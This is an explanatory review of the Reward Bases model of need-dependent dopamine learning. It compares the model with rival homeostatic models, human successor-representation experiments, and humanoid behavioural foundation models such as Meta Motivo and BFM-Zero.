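Millidge and colleagues simulated the salt-lever experiment with a salt lever and a juice lever that appeared in random order over 100 trials. During training, they set the weights to −1 for salt and 1 for juice. With about 50 pairings per lever and a learning rate of 0.1, each value gets more than 99 per cent of the way to its correct level, so the agent valued the salt lever at about −1. To represent the drug injections, Millidge and colleagues changed the salt weight to 0.5, and the lever's value became 0.5 without further learning. A standard temporal-difference learner still valued it at −1.

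The result depends on the assumptions that the animal can sense how much salt it is receiving and that it has a built-in place for a salt value, which training fills in. The rat therefore has to learn that this lever leads to salt, but not that salt is worth tracking.

The researchers fitted most of the simulation's numbers to the rats' behaviour. They converted values into approach behaviour with a straight line, setting its slope and height from the rats' responses to the two levers before the injections. A line can always pass through two points, so this match was guaranteed. They then chose the weight of 0.5 because it matched the depleted rats. The only result the simulation could have got wrong was the rats' unchanged response to the sucrose lever. It got this right, but so would any model that stores salt and sugar separately.

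The negative weight needs more justification. Millidge and colleagues suggest that each weight could be proportional to the gap between the ideal level of something in the body and its current level. A rat with more sodium than it needs would then have a negative weight for salt, and a depleted rat a positive one. This would give the right sign even during a rat's first shortage. But a rat at exactly its ideal level would have a weight of zero and should not mind a mouthful of 9 per cent salt, which is hard to believe. Changing the weight from −1 to 0.5 also makes the most disgusting salt solution the best one, the objection that *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had raised to negative multipliers.

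The second simulation used the dopamine recordings of Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose rats had filled up on either food pellets or sucrose before working for both. Each lever usually gave its own reward, but on 5 per cent of trials it gave four times as much, and on 15 per cent it gave the other reward. With these odds, the food lever's values should settle at 1 for food (0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 4) and 0.15 for sucrose. The model treats dopamine release as the sum of the prediction errors for food and sucrose, each multiplied by the need for that reward.

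Suppose that after a meal of sucrose the weights are 1 for food and 0.3 for sucrose. The food lever should trigger a response of about 1.05 and the sucrose lever about 0.45, before the rat has received either reward. Four portions of food should produce a response of about 2.96 on arrival, and four of sucrose about 0.75. The recorded responses followed the same order.

Millidge and colleagues fitted the two weights after the meal as free parameters, using eight measurements together. They considered only solutions in which the reward the rats still wanted had at least as much weight as the other. The fit could therefore have shown that the meal had no effect, but not that it had an effect in the wrong direction.

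The timing is a bigger problem. The simulated agent has one event for each lever, but the rats saw a cue five seconds before the lever came out. On the trials in question, the cue identified the lever, so a temporal-difference error should occur at the cue and almost none should be left when the lever appears. But on the first trial after the meal, Papageorgiou's rats showed a difference at the lever and not at the cue.

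### A smaller store and what it leaves out

Millidge and colleagues compared their method with the successor representation in a simulated room of 6 × 6 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at any time. Each episode started with the agent on a random square and ended when it reached the valuable object. From time to time, a different object became the valuable one. The two methods performed about equally well across a wide range of settings, and both did better than a single-value learner, which had to relearn everything after each switch.

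The successor representation stored the expected number of visits to each of the 36 squares from every square, or 1,296 numbers. The Reward Bases agent stored one value per square for each of the three objects, or 108 numbers. The gap grows with the size of the maze. With 1,000 squares and three reward types, the successor representation would store a million numbers and Reward Bases would store 3,000.

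Both agents still needed some retraining after each switch. Millidge and colleagues think this was probably because the agents had learned only approximate values from limited experience. The two-door problem may also have contributed, because both agents had learned their predictions while heading for the old object. In an earlier demonstration of the method, the agent moved at random, so its behaviour did not depend on the weights and this problem could not arise.

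Reward Bases stores less because it discards information about where things happen. If the food moves from one corner of a room to another, an agent that predicts how often it will visit each square can change the reward it assigns to those two corners, and its estimates for every other square change immediately. An agent that has stored only how much food lies ahead has to relearn that amount for each square. Sutton and Barto's rat has the same problem when it finds less food in the best goal box. It is as hungry as before, so no weight has changed, and the value at the first fork stays too high.

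Illness raises a similar difficulty. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for the pellets that had made them sick, but they presumably still needed food, so a single weight for food would not explain the change. The model could give those pellets their own reward type, much as the satiety simulation already separates pellets from sucrose, although both provide energy. But a brain that did this for every food would need a much longer list of reward types, and the list would no longer be one of bodily needs. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the built-in types may include water, salt, protein, carbohydrate, sex and social rewards, and that the brain may learn others. They leave it to future experiments to determine which types dopamine neurons represent.

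### Nineteen neurons in one monkey

If each reward type has its own prediction error, dopamine neurons should differ in which rewards they respond to. To test this, Millidge and colleagues needed recordings of single dopamine neurons from an animal that saw cues for different kinds of reward, and they knew of only one published study that had them. In that study, Lak and colleagues taught a monkey that five pictures stood for three volumes of juice and two amounts of banana. The monkey's choices between pictures showed how much it valued each reward. It preferred the largest juice reward (0.9 millilitres), followed by the larger amount of banana (1.5 grams). They then recorded from 19 dopamine neurons while showing the monkey one picture at a time and giving it the reward 1.5 seconds later.

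The correlation between the neurons' responses to the two favourites was close to zero and slightly negative. If all the neurons signalled one shared error, each should have fired more for both favourites, and those that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other. When Millidge and colleagues shuffled the trials for the two pictures 1,000 times, the correlation was higher than in the real data every time. Two neurons fired substantially less after the picture for the larger amount of banana, as a neuron that signals errors only about liquid should, because banana provides less liquid than the average reward in the experiment.

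When tested individually, all 19 neurons fired more for pictures the monkey valued more. In 7 of them, the effect of value also depended significantly on whether the reward was juice or banana, while chance alone would produce about one such neuron. These preferences were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between the first and second halves of the session. A model that gave each picture its own response had a worse balance of fit and simplicity, which suggests that the neurons preferred a type of reward rather than a particular picture.

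Most of the neurons responded to some mixture of the two reward types and few to only one, which rules out the simplest version of the model, in which each need has its own set of dopamine neurons. To find out whether a brain could learn separate values from mixed signals, Millidge and colleagues simulated a network of 10 dopamine neurons with random connections to 50 neurons in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia where the model stores values. After 100,000 training trials, when only juice was needed, the network's output matched the value of the juice pictures and was close to zero for the banana pictures. The reverse was true when only banana was needed.

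In this network, the dopamine neurons' bursts carry the prediction errors, and their slower background activity carries the current needs, which turn the striatal neurons' responses up or down. During training, the weights always lay between 0 and 1. The simulation therefore does not show that such a network could learn about something unpleasant and later treat it as attractive, as animals did with the salt lever. It is also unclear how a need could push a neuron's response below zero.

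The evidence comes from one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call it preliminary. It also covers only half of their theory, because the monkey wanted both food and drink throughout. The recordings therefore cannot show whether a change in need would have changed the neurons' responses to the pictures.

Another explanation for the differences between neurons is the feature-specific prediction error model that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to Millidge and colleagues, it assumes that each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of the animal's situation. Together, the neurons still signal one ordinary prediction error, which trains a single value. Neurons that happened to receive more information about the juice pictures would respond more to them, even though the monkey had no separate values for juice and banana. The monkey data do not exclude this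 explanation. An experimenter could test it by recording the same neurons when the monkey was thirsty and again when it was hungry. If the monkey had only a single value, the responses to the pictures would not change until it had received the rewards in its new state.

Other findings make specialised dopamine neurons plausible but do not establish what they do. Infusing food or water directly into animals' stomachs raised the background firing of separate groups of dopamine neurons. Insects have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water, courtship and punishment. In mammals, a single dopamine neuron reaches on average only about 2.7 per cent of the striatum on one side of the brain, so different neurons could train different values there.

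Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, measured how dopamine neurons in mice responded to drops of water and salt solution. When the mice were thirsty, water increased activity in the ventral tegmental area, while the stronger salt solution made activity rise briefly and then fall below the resting level. When the mice were short of sodium, activity rose for salt and fell for water. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens followed the same pattern. But these measurements combine light from many cells, so they cannot show whether the same neurons responded to both liquids. Fry and colleagues explained their mouse recordings as the sum of separate errors for each sensory feature of an outcome, but many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same sum.

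### Learning less about what the body does not need

In the basic version of the model, an animal learns about every reward type equally well, whether or not it currently needs that reward. This would best prepare it for future needs, but real animals don't seem to learn this way. In one experiment, fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it substantially more often than an equally tasty alternative they had first encountered while full. In another, animals encountered a food cue while full, and their dopamine neurons later responded to the food but not to the cue, as though the animals had never learned the connection.

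Millidge and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which need scales the prediction error itself. They point out that this would speed up learning when the body is in trouble and save the energy of changing connections in the brain when it is not. In their equations, the need enters twice:

ΔVᵢ = α mᵢ² δᵢ

One factor of mᵢ comes from scaling the error, and the other comes from the learning rule, which reduces the square of the scaled error. A need of 0.5 therefore slows learning to a quarter of its normal speed, and a need of 0.1 slows it to a hundredth.

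Whether an animal can reverse its response to a cue now depends on how it felt about the outcome during training. Learning speed scales with the square of the weight, so an animal learns about an outcome it dislikes (a weight of −1) as fast as about one it wants (a weight of 1). That is why the salt simulation, which used this version, still worked. An animal that is indifferent to the outcome learns nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 pairings take the stored value 99 per cent of the way to its final level at a weight of −1, 72 per cent at 0.5 and only 5 per cent at 0.1. When the weight later rises to 1, the cue for the disliked outcome becomes strongly attractive, while the cue trained at 0.1 has almost no value.

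This implies, oddly, that a rat trained with a salt solution it barely noticed should respond less to the salt cue in its first salt shortage than a rat trained with a disgusting one. The weaker solution also contains less salt, so an experimenter would have to control for that, perhaps by using the same solution for all the rats and varying their sodium level during training.

Reward Bases has more trouble explaining the recordings by Cone and colleagues, in which dopamine release responded to a salt cue only after long experience of salt as something good. Need-scaled learning could explain this if salt had a weight close to zero for rats with normal sodium. But the simulation of the salt lever needs a weight of −1 for such rats, and both experiments used strong salt solutions. With a weight of −1, Cone's rats should have learned the cue quickly, and their dopamine response should have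 turned positive as soon as they needed salt. The model can explain both results only if the reversal at the lever does not depend on dopamine release, and that would undercut its account of how dopamine neurons carry the needs.

### What rival models expect on the first trial

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, begin with the body's needs and derive reward from them. They describe the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity it regulates, such as sodium, water or temperature. Drive is a measure of how far this point is from the ideal, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

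r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the present state and K is what the outcome adds to it. They proved that, for an animal that discounts the future, maximizing this reward is the same as keeping the body as close as possible to its ideal state.

Drive rises faster than the shortage does. As a simple example that meets their conditions, let the drive for one need be the square of the distance from the ideal. A rat that is 3 units short of sodium then has a drive of 9. Two units of salt reduce it to 1, a reward of 8. At the ideal level, the same 2 units would raise the drive from 0 to 4, a reward of −4. Salt is therefore pleasant for a rat in need and unpleasant for a rat in balance, without anyone having to choose a negative weight. Seven units would be unpleasant even for the depleted rat, with a reward of 9 − 16 = −7, whereas with a fixed positive weight more salt is always better.

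Keramati and Gutkin also show that a linear approximation of their reward multiplies the amount of an outcome by a weight that depends on the deficit, which is the kind of reward *Reward Bases* uses. When a rat's salt level is ideal, this weight is zero, so the approximation misses the rat's disgust for strong salt.

Drive determines what an outcome is worth when it arrives, but what the animal does before then depends on how it learns. In the simpler form of the theory, it learns the value of each action in each internal state by trial and error. Keramati and Gutkin recognize that such a learner must have experienced an internal state to know whether an action is good in it. A rat short of salt for the first time would therefore not value the salt cue more until it had tasted salt in that state.

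A different form of homeostatic reinforcement learning simulates an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked keys for water. The agent learns how much water each key delivers and calculates how much that water would reduce its drive from its present state. If it expected 2 units of salt from the salt lever, it would value the lever at −4 before the injections and 8 afterwards. The theory therefore predicts an instant reversal only if the animal stores expected outcomes, not just values.

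The two later models of salt appetite store values. The one in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has a single need and updates the value of drinking a solution only after the agent has drunk it. The researchers tuned it to a ten-minute, two-bottle test with depleted rats. The rats drank about equal amounts of sodium and lithium solutions, which taste alike, but little potassium solution. In the model, the agent starts with an inborn estimate of how much a salty taste will help, so the first taste during a shortage already produces a positive error. The agent then corrects the estimate according to how its sodium level changes. The model predicts that depleted rats given only lithium solution will drink it at first and later stop.

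Ozawa and colleagues extended the approach to two needs, water and sodium, and reproduced their mice's dopamine responses to water and salt solution. They trained and tested each simulated agent under the same kind of deprivation. The real mice had also practised with salt solution for at least three days while short of sodium, so neither the simulation nor the experiment includes a first trial in a new state of deprivation.

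Smith and Read's 2022 multiple-attribute model modifies Berridge's κ equation, in which bodily state adjusts a cue's learned value. It divides an outcome into attributes, each with its own value. Suppose strong salt has a sodium attribute worth 1 and a harshness attribute worth −2, and κ multiplies only the first. With normal sodium, κ is 1 and the total is −1, so the rat dislikes strong salt. When κ rises to 5, the total becomes 3 and the rat is attracted to it. Multiplying by a positive number can therefore turn disgust into attraction, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for adding.

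| Model | What the animal stores | Response to the salt cue when need is new |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Bases*, basic version | Amount of each reward type ahead | Reverses at once |
| *Reward Bases*, learning scaled by need | The same, but little about outcomes that did not matter | Reverses at once if the salt was disliked, hardly changes if it was neutral |
| Keramati and Gutkin, learning by trial and error | Value of each action in each bodily state | No attraction until the animal tastes salt |
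| Keramati and Gutkin, with expected outcomes | Expected outcome of each action | Reverses at once |
| The 2023 sodium model and Ozawa and colleagues | Value of drinking each solution | Old value remains until the animal drinks |
| Lee and colleagues | One value, trained by many partial errors | Old value remains until new rewards arrive |
| Smith and Read | Value of each attribute | Reverses at once |

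The salt lever result supports the models that reverse at once, but Dickinson and Balleine's sugar-water experiment is a problem for both groups of models. Only rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever they had learned to press while hungry. The basic version of *Reward Bases* predicts that all the rats would prefer it, because they had all learned that the lever led to water. If hungry rats with plenty to drink have a water weight near zero, the need-scaled version predicts that none would prefer it, because no rat had pressed the lever while thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin's two versions fail in the same two ways.

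Both experiments would be consistent with an animal that learns its weight for sugar water by drinking it, while its body sets the weight for salt. Millidge and colleagues allow for learned weights, for example for abstract rewards such as money, but do not simulate them.

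## People tested after rewards change and after routes change

In experiments with people, the experimenter can assign a monetary value to an outcome and then change it without altering anyone's body. The experimenter can also keep the value the same and change the route that leads to the outcome. Using both changes can show whether people plan or rely on stored predictions, but changing the value alone cannot.

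### Swapped rewards and swapped links

Suppose a person watches two chains of three pictures. Chain A runs from A1 to A2 to A3 and ends with 10 points, and chain B runs from B1 to B2 to B3 and ends with 1 point. The person then sees only the last two pictures of each chain, after the experimenter has swapped either the rewards or the links. If the rewards are swapped, A3 gives 1 point and B3 gives 10. If the links are swapped, A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, but A3 and B3 give the same points as before. In both cases A2 now leads to 1 point and B2 to 10, so someone choosing between A1 and B1 should switch to B1.

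The table gives the value that three kinds of learner would place on the starting pictures, ignoring discounting.

| What the learner relies on | A1 and B1 after swapped rewards | A1 and B1 after swapped links |
|---|---|---|
| Single stored values | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Stored outcome predictions | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Planning with a model | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

Only swapping the links distinguishes stored predictions from planning, because the stored prediction for A1 still includes a visit to A3 after the swap. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success after either a reward change or a link change as a sign of planning, because people choose between starting pictures they have not seen since the change.

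A person might also mix planning with single stored values. That would weaken the response to both changes equally, so it cannot explain why someone adjusts better to new rewards than to new links.

### Two experiments and a mixed model

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments testing for this difference. In one, 58 people each played 20 games with chains of faces, scenes and objects. The rewards changed in eight games, the links in another eight, and nothing in the remaining four. The players made no choices along the way. Before and after the change, they rated which starting picture they preferred, and the experimenters measured how much the rating changed.

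Ratings changed more after a reward swap than after a link swap (a standardized difference of about 0.4), and far more after a link swap than when nothing had changed (about 1.2). People therefore adapted fairly well to new links, which they could not have done with stored predictions alone, but less well than a planner should.

Momennejad and colleagues explained this with a model that averages the ratings of a planner and of an agent with stored predictions. Suppose the planner supplies 70 per cent of the average. After swapped links, the planner values A1 at 1 and B1 at 10, while the agent with stored predictions still values them at 10 and 1. The averages are 3.7 and 7.3, so the person switches to B1, but the change in preference is 70 per cent as large as after swapped rewards.

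The model's good fit to this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the researchers fitted two adjustable numbers to the group's two average scores. One number sets the planner's share and the other converts values into ratings. Together they can always match the two scores if the one for swapped links is lower. The model's averaging is also only a stand-in for whatever the brain does. Momennejad and colleagues speculate that people may instead replay remembered events during pauses and use them to correct their stored predictions.

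A planner who learned links more slowly than rewards would show the same difference. The other experiment was designed to rule this out. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle online, choosing between two halls and then between treasure rooms. Of 115 people, 27 were excluded because they failed to learn the best route in at least one game, which left 88. The experiment added a third kind of change, called policy revaluation, in which the smallest treasure became the largest. Its room was off the hall that people had learned to avoid, and even in that hall they had learned to pick a different room.

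Only a reward has changed here, so a planner who learns links slowly should do well. An agent with stored predictions should fail, like the agent at the two doors, because its prediction for the hall includes only the room it used to prefer.

People switched halls about as often after policy revaluation as after a change of links, and less often than after an ordinary change of reward. Compared with the game in which no switch was needed, the odds of switching were about 22 times as high after an ordinary reward change, 12 times as high after policy revaluation and 10 times as high after a change of links. This is evidence against the slow-learning planner, although each person made only one test choice per game.

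### A repeat with a different third result

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a longer version of the castle task online with 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at levels that put their health at risk. Some looked for cash in a virtual apartment, and others collected glasses of their favourite drink in a virtual bar. The route had five stages, and the links between the third and fourth changed.

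The main result was much stronger than before. Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the odds of adjusting to a changed reward were more than 1,000 times the odds of adjusting to changed links. After the links changed, people switched no more often than in the control game, where switching was a mistake. The apartment route was two stages longer than the castle route, which may have made planning harder.

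By contrast, people adjusted to policy revaluation as well as they did to an ordinary change of reward, so the result that Momennejad and colleagues had used as evidence against the slow-learning planner did not appear. A planner with a high learning rate for rewards (0.9) and a low one for links (0.3) reproduced the new pattern.

Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which people store predictions that assume random choices. If someone expects to pick each of two rooms off a hall half the time, the prediction for the hall includes half a visit to each. If the reward in one room then rises from nothing to €45, the hall's value rises by €22.50, even if the person had always chosen the other room. People could learn such predictions at the start of each game, when the program forced them to take every path once. The predictions would still be wrong after the links changed.

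The researchers devised this explanation after seeing the data. It fitted better than the slow-learning planner (an average score of 141 against 148, where lower is better), and mixing in some single stored values improved the fit further. But the researchers acknowledge that the data cannot firmly distinguish the two explanations.

Response times do not settle the matter either. In the picture experiment, people took longer to answer after swapped links than after swapped rewards, which Momennejad and colleagues took as a hint of extra planning. In the bar and apartment experiment, low-risk drinkers in the apartment were faster after changed links (529 milliseconds against 576), which Musial and colleagues took as evidence against planning. Both readings are reasonable, because people mostly solved the problem in the picture experiment and mostly failed it in the apartment. But if both slower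 and faster responses can be read as favouring stored predictions, response times are weak support for them.

The researchers sometimes placed the new reward on a familiar path, in a spot that had never been rewarded. People adjusted to it about as well as to a larger reward in a spot that had already been rewarded. They had apparently kept predictions about places that had never held a reward, which an agent with successor features learned only from past rewards might not do.

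In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely less on stored predictions and more on single stored values, and the two groups did not differ in this respect. The reward also changed from cash to drinks there, so the setting may not be the only cause.

### Old solutions under new prices

These experiments changed the rewards at particular places. Successor features also lead to a prediction for people given a whole new set of weights. If they use generalized policy improvement, they should choose the best policy they already know, even if a better one exists.

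Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, tested this with a two-step task in which outcomes had several features and the rewards for those features changed. They ran three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one. They compared people's choices with those of an agent that reuses policies, a planner, a learner that stores a single value for each choice, and a universal value function approximator, which takes the reward weights as part of its input and estimates values for new weights from its experience with similar ones.

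Most people who learned the task behaved like the agent that reuses policies, although a minority behaved more like the universal learner. Excluding people who didn't learn the task makes sense, because they had no good policy to reuse, but it leaves open how they would respond to new weights.

Sam Hall-McMaster and three colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, followed it up in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, scanning the brains of 38 people as they played a game. Players saw the prices of three kinds of gem, then chose one of four cities, each with its own stock of gems. They knew that their profit was the number of each kind times its price, added up. The stocks stayed fixed within each of six blocks but changed between blocks, so players had to learn them by trial and error each time.

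The table shows the stocks with two of the four price lists used in training and one of the four new lists.

| City | Gems of each kind | Profit at training prices (1, −1, 0) | Profit at training prices (−2, 1, 0) | Profit at new prices (−1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 50, 110 | 70 | −190 | 40 |
| B | 90, 80, 190 | 10 | −100 | 180 |
| C | 140, 150, 40 | −10 | −130 | 50 |
| D | 60, 200, 20 | −140 | 80 | 160 |

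City A or D was best under every training list, and B or C was best under every new one. At the new prices shown, a planner who knows all the stocks picks B. Someone who considers only the two cities that were best in training picks D, which is slightly worse. The players received no feedback on the new lists, so they could not learn the better choice from their results.

Participants chose A or D on 69 per cent of these trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. When they chose A or D, they picked the better of the two 93 per cent of the time, so they were not simply repeating a favourite. They earned an average of 147 points per choice, compared with 165 for always choosing the better of A and D and 180 for full planning.

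### What the choices cannot rule out

The gem game takes one step, so a successor feature is just the number of gems in the city. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that a person who plans with a good memory of cities A and D and a poor memory of B and C would make the same choices as someone who reuses policies. When they asked people after the scan to estimate how many gems each city held, those with larger errors for the cities that had been poor choices in training were more likely to reuse the old policies.

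The price lists allow an even simpler version of this explanation. One kind of gem had a price of zero in every training list. If a player ignored that kind and planned perfectly with the other two, then on three of the four new lists they would make the same choice as someone who reuses the better training city. On the fourth, with prices (1, 1, −1), they would value C at 290 and D at 260 and choose C, as a full planner would. People followed the reuse prediction on the other three lists and split evenly between C and D on the fourth.

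Few players probably ignored the gem completely, because they knew after the first block that it would matter later. A vaguer memory of it could still have shifted their choices in the same direction. Hall-McMaster and colleagues instead suggest that some people used something like a universal value function, because the fourth list resembled the training lists less than the others did.

The players also had little to gain from considering all four cities, because the best one earned only 10 to 20 points more than the better of A and D. They saw the prices for two seconds, waited about three and a half more, and then had a second and a half to choose. Working out the profit for all four cities from memory takes 12 multiplications, compared with six for two cities. People with more time or more to gain might have considered B and C as well.

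### Old policies in brain activity

The scanner measured changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a program on the training trials to tell from this signal which of four cities a person was seeing, then applied it to trials with new prices. Guessing would give each city a probability of 25 per cent. The program gave the better training city an average of 28.1 per cent in the occipitotemporal cortex, which processes what people see, and 25.9 per cent in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers link to choosing actions by context. These effects are small but statistically reliable. In both regions, the program gave the better training city a higher probability than the city that was actually best.

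In the visual region, the signal was present as soon as the cities appeared on the screen. Blood flow lags brain activity by several seconds, so people had probably begun to recall the old cities after seeing the prices. This signal remained when the researchers left out evidence for the city the person went on to choose, but the signal in the prefrontal region did not, so the prefrontal signal may reflect the choice itself. People with a stronger signal in the visual region reused the better training city more often (correlation 0.45).

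This is reasonable evidence that people bring old solutions to mind when they face new prices. Evidence for successor features would also require brain activity that represents the predicted gems, and the researchers found none in the four regions they examined. They developed their program for reading gem numbers on a different memory task, which may have made it less sensitive. People may also have calculated the answer the first time they saw a new list and remembered it the other four times in the block. Either could explain why the researchers found no such activity, but it is also possible that the brain ranks old cities without predicting how many gems each one holds.

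Samuel Gershman is an author of all four human studies, so more independent replications would help.

### A price list and a need for salt

In the gem game, the weights were on the screen and the players knew how to use them. They already wanted money, and a new price list changed only how to get it. In the picture and castle experiments, people learned about a changed reward by visiting the place where they received it, much as the rat in Sutton and Barto's maze learns about the goal box. The salt-deprived rats had no price list and had not tasted salt since it became valuable to them. The human tasks can therefore show how people use a new weight once they have it, but they show little about how a body produces one.

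The experiments on people offer a design that none of the salt experiments used, in which the outcome that follows each cue changes after training. An experimenter could teach rats with normal sodium that one tone leads to a lever and then salt, and that another tone leads to a different lever and then sucrose. The experimenter would next present the levers without the tones, with the salt and sucrose swapped, and then deplete the rats of sodium. On first hearing the tones again, a rat that relied on stored predictions should still be drawn to the tone that used to lead to salt, while a rat that planned should prefer the other tone, because its lever now leads to salt.

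## Humanoid agents given a new reward after training

The agents that used successor features on the levers and in the four rooms had only a few features. Researchers have since applied the idea to humanoid robots, using hundreds of features learned by a network. After training, an engineer can write a new reward. A short calculation turns the reward into a list of numbers, which selects the policy that the network follows. Robotics researchers call such a network a behavioural foundation model.

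The strongest results of 2026 come from *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained one policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and then froze it. The researchers wrote rewards for carrying, pushing and kicking a box to a target. In simulation, the policy got the box within 20 centimetres of the target in 94.3 per cent of carrying attempts, 75 per cent of pushing attempts and 70 per cent of kicking attempts. OmniContact, a rival system that plans motions for the robot to follow, scored 92.7, 42 and 1.3 per cent. When the researchers knocked the robot over halfway through carrying, I-BFM still delivered the box in 89.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 1.3 per cent for OmniContact.

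The tasks were not entirely new to I-BFM, because its training data included recordings of carrying, pushing and kicking. The data had no recordings of moving a box from one height to another, but I-BFM managed that too. Each task needed several rewards, for phases such as lifting and lowering, and the system switched between them according to the box's distance, contact and progress. Han and colleagues show the physical robot carrying, pushing and kicking boxes and trying again after failures, but give no success rates for it.

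In *P-BFM* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues gave a G1 robot a depth camera and a reward for moving forward with its pelvis at a certain height. The robot climbed stair-like steps without further training, adjusting its stride to what the camera showed. The 256 numbers computed from the reward contained no information about the terrain, so the same numbers worked on flat ground and on steps.

### One network for many policies

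A list of separately stored policies, like the one the agent used at the two doors, cannot cover every set of weights a person might choose. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced the list with a single network. Besides the situation and the action, the network takes a vector z that identifies a policy, typically the weights for which that policy is best. It predicts the outcome features under that policy, and the agent multiplies them by its current weights w:

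Q = ψ(s, a, z) · w

The input z selects the behaviour to predict, and w sets the value of each outcome. At door A, with w set to the new weights (2, 0.5), setting z to the old weights (−1, 0.5) gives a value of 0.45, because the old policy presses for juice. Setting z to the new weights gives 1.8 if the network has learned enough about salt-seeking to predict it. The agent can also try several values of z and take the highest result. This is generalized policy improvement without a separate network for each policy.

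If the agent always sets z equal to w, its accuracy under new weights depends entirely on how well the network generalizes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) points out that this case is equivalent to a universal value function, the approach a minority of people seemed to use in the experiments by Tomov and colleagues.

The network still needs features to predict. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) describes where these features come from as one of two fundamental questions in building such an agent. Salt and juice are enough as features for a task with two levers, but a humanoid's body state has hundreds of measurements, and a useful reward could depend on any combination of them.

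### Learning the features too

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed an answer in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). They started from predicted visits to every situation, as in Dayan's original successor representation. A humanoid can be in endlessly many situations, so they approximated each prediction with two short vectors:

predicted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

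The forward representation, F, summarizes where an action leads if the agent then follows policy z. The backward representation, B, summarizes a situation as a destination. ρ(s′) is how common situation s′ is in the agent's stored experience. The agent learns F and B together with a temporal-difference rule that predicts visits to situations, so it needs no reward. For each z, it also learns a policy that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

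Touati and Ollivier proved that if the approximation were exact for every z, the agent would have the best policy for every possible reward. The approximation cannot be exact with a few hundred numbers per vector. The weighted-sum identity for successor features still applies, because F contains the successor features of a set of features computed from B.

Researchers are still debating how best to learn the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simpler method, learning them by predicting the next state, makes the features collapse and perform poorly. Adding a term that keeps the features distinct made the method competitive with more complicated ones.

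### Turning a reward into an index vector

Once training is over, the engineer takes a sample of situations from stored experience and scores each one with the new reward. The program multiplies each situation's B by its score and averages the results:

z = average of B(s) × r(s)

This works because the value of an action is the sum, over future situations, of predicted visits times reward. F is the same in every term, so it can be factored out, leaving this average. The agent then runs the policy with index z.

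Suppose the lever agent has stored ten moments, two of them sips of salt, two sips of juice and six with no drink. Training might have settled on B = (5, 0) for salt, (0, 5) for juice and (0, 0) for the rest, with F = (0.9, 0) for the salt lever and (0, 0.9) for the juice lever. Salt makes up a fifth of the stored moments, so the salt lever predicts 0.9 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.9 units of salt, as before. If salt is now worth 2 and juice 0.5, the average is

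z = ((2 × 5 × 2) / 10, (2 × 5 × 0.5) / 10) = (2, 0.5)

The index vector is the list of reward weights from the earlier example, and F · z gives 1.8 for the salt lever and 0.45 for the juice lever.

As with the lever agent, a person has to supply the new worth, here as a score for each sampled situation.

### Meta Motivo

Plain forward-backward training tends to fail on a body as unstable as a humanoid's, because random exploration rarely produces anything useful and the agent can end up with only a few policies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, steered the training towards human movement. They used 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours, and trained a second network to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones. The agent earned credit for movements the network could not distinguish.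 The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human body with 23 powered joints.

The researchers tested Meta Motivo on 45 rewards it had not trained on, for behaviours that ranged from slow poses to fast movement. On average, it earned 61 per cent as much reward as TD3, a standard algorithm that they trained from scratch on each reward. This comparison slightly favours TD3, because TD3's score on each task was the best of five training runs, while Meta Motivo's was an average over five. Across rewards, target poses and imitation of recorded motions together, Meta Motivo reached 73.4 per cent of the performance of the best specialized methods. A version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million earned 72 per cent as much reward as TD3.

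A planner that searched for good actions during the task earned about 18 per cent more reward than the smaller Meta Motivo. The planner took at least half an hour for each episode of 300 steps, while Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds, mostly to score stored experience and compute the vector.

Although Meta Motivo received lower rewards than TD3, fifty people who watched clips of both agents judged that the two succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83 per cent of comparisons and TD3's in 4 per cent. Part of TD3's lead may therefore have come from movements that scored well but looked odd.

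### BFM-Zero on a physical robot

The G1 was the first real humanoid to run such a model. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained its policy in simulation on 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. They varied the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise during training so that the policy would work on the real robot. The policy received only what the robot's own sensors could measure, plus a short history.

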